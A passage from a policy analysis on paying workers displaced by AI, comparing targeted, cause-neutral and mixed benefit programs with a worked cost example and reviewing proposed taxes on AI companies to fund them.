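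The limit of one million participants is shaky. The institute bases it partly on total layoffs of about a million a year, but it also writes that 80,000 workers were about 6% of manufacturing layoffs, which implies 1.3 million in manufacturing alone. It gives a range of 1.2 million to 3 million for the long-term unemployed, whom it considers most likely to use the program. If 3 million people joined at the same average cost, the program would cost nearly $18 billion. The cost per person could also rise, because many workers certified under TAA never entered training.

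Equitable Growth prefers a high minimum level of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who suffer unusual harm from something like AI. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace is no excuse for waiting to help workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly favors a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason." But Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would call for other policies too, because a year of benefits would not solve the problem of a worker whose occupation had disappeared.

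### Three programs for the same 1,000 people

Suppose employers in one city lay off 1,000 people, 200 of them because of AI, and a full payment is $12,000.

A targeted program pays only people whose job loss the agency attributes to AI. Of the 200 people whom AI displaced, 160 apply and the agency approves 120. Of the other 800, 240 apply and the agency wrongly approves 80. Each investigation costs $1,000 and takes four months.

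A cause-neutral program uses unemployment records to pay 90% of each group within three weeks, at an administrative cost of $100 per person. A mixed program pays the same 900 people $4,000 each in three weeks. It then investigates the same 400 applications as the targeted program and pays an extra $8,000 to each of the 200 people it approves.

| | Targeted | Cause-neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
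| Displaced by AI, paid $12,000 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Displaced by AI, paid $4,000 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Displaced by AI, paid nothing | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Others paid $12,000 | 80 | 720 | 80 |
| Others paid $4,000 | 0 | 0 | 640 |
| Others paid nothing | 720 | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of payments | $2.4 million | $10.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Cost of administration | $400,000 | $90,000 | $490,000 |
| First payment | 4 months | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

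Whether a payment counts as an error depends on its purpose. If the aim is to compensate people for losses caused by AI, the cause-neutral program wrongly pays 720 people a total of $8.64 million. If the aim is to help people who have lost a job, those payments are correct, and the targeted program's largest error is leaving 720 other people with nothing.

Targeting has a clear advantage when money is short. A cause-neutral program with the targeted program's total budget of $2.8 million could pay its 900 recipients only about $3,000 each. People displaced by AI would get about $540,000 in total, compared with $1.44 million from the targeted program.

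That advantage shrinks as AI causes a larger share of the layoffs. If it caused 800 of the 1,000, the targeted program would cost $6.7 million at the same rates of application and approval, while the cause-neutral program would still cost $10.89 million. That is 1.6 times as much, instead of almost four times. The targeted program would leave 320 people displaced by AI without payment, compared with 80 under the cause-neutral program.

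The mixed program costs about half as much as the cause-neutral one and gets some money to people just as quickly. It also makes mistakes about cause less harmful, because a worker who is wrongly refused the supplement still gets $4,000. But the supplement must be large enough to justify the investigations. If the program paid everyone $10,000 and added only $2,000 for AI displacement, the agency would spend $400,000 on investigations to distribute $400,000 in supplements. For a supplement that small, a list of eligible occupations would make more sense.

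### Charging AI companies without tracing each layoff

A program can raise money from AI without proving that AI caused each recipient's job loss. Kelly's bill would do this by taxing digital advertising revenue, AI use measured by the data it generates, and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would pay for career programs and small-business support, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Kelly introduced the bill on September 24, 2026, without co-sponsors, and his office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise.

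As with the fixed-rate levy in New Jersey's S1840, companies would gain nothing by disputing a worker's claim. But the tax on advertising is only loosely connected to AI displacement, since a company can sell a lot of advertising without replacing anyone's staff.

Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data center operators to fund help for workers. In his August 2026 white paper for the Senate Finance Committee, he argues that a tax borne mainly by new data centers would fall most heavily on the largest cloud computing companies. Those companies might pass some of the tax on to their customers, including businesses whose AI use displaces nobody.

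Senator Bernie Sanders would go further with a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give the government half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support services such as education and health care. People could benefit without having lost a job, so no one would need to identify the applicants whom AI kept from being hired.

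A legislature that wanted to link the levy more closely to displacement could base it on a group estimate. In the example of 1,000 layoffs, the cause-neutral program pays out $10.8 million. If researchers estimate that AI caused 20% of the layoffs, AI companies would pay $2.16 million and general taxation would cover the other $8.64 million. Nobody would have to identify which 200 people AI displaced. If the estimate fell to 15%, the companies' share would drop to $1.62 million, but every worker would still receive $12,000. An estimate that was too low would therefore cost taxpayers money, but it would not cost workers their compensation, as wrongful refusals do in a targeted program.

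Congress tried something similar for trade. The 1974 law created a TAA trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation, according to Equitable Growth. An AI fund would need reserves because its revenue might not rise and fall with layoffs. If competition between AI companies drives down prices, a tax on their excess profits could raise little in the same year that cheap AI displaces many people. Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which could cover such a shortfall for a time, but the fund would eventually have to repay the money.
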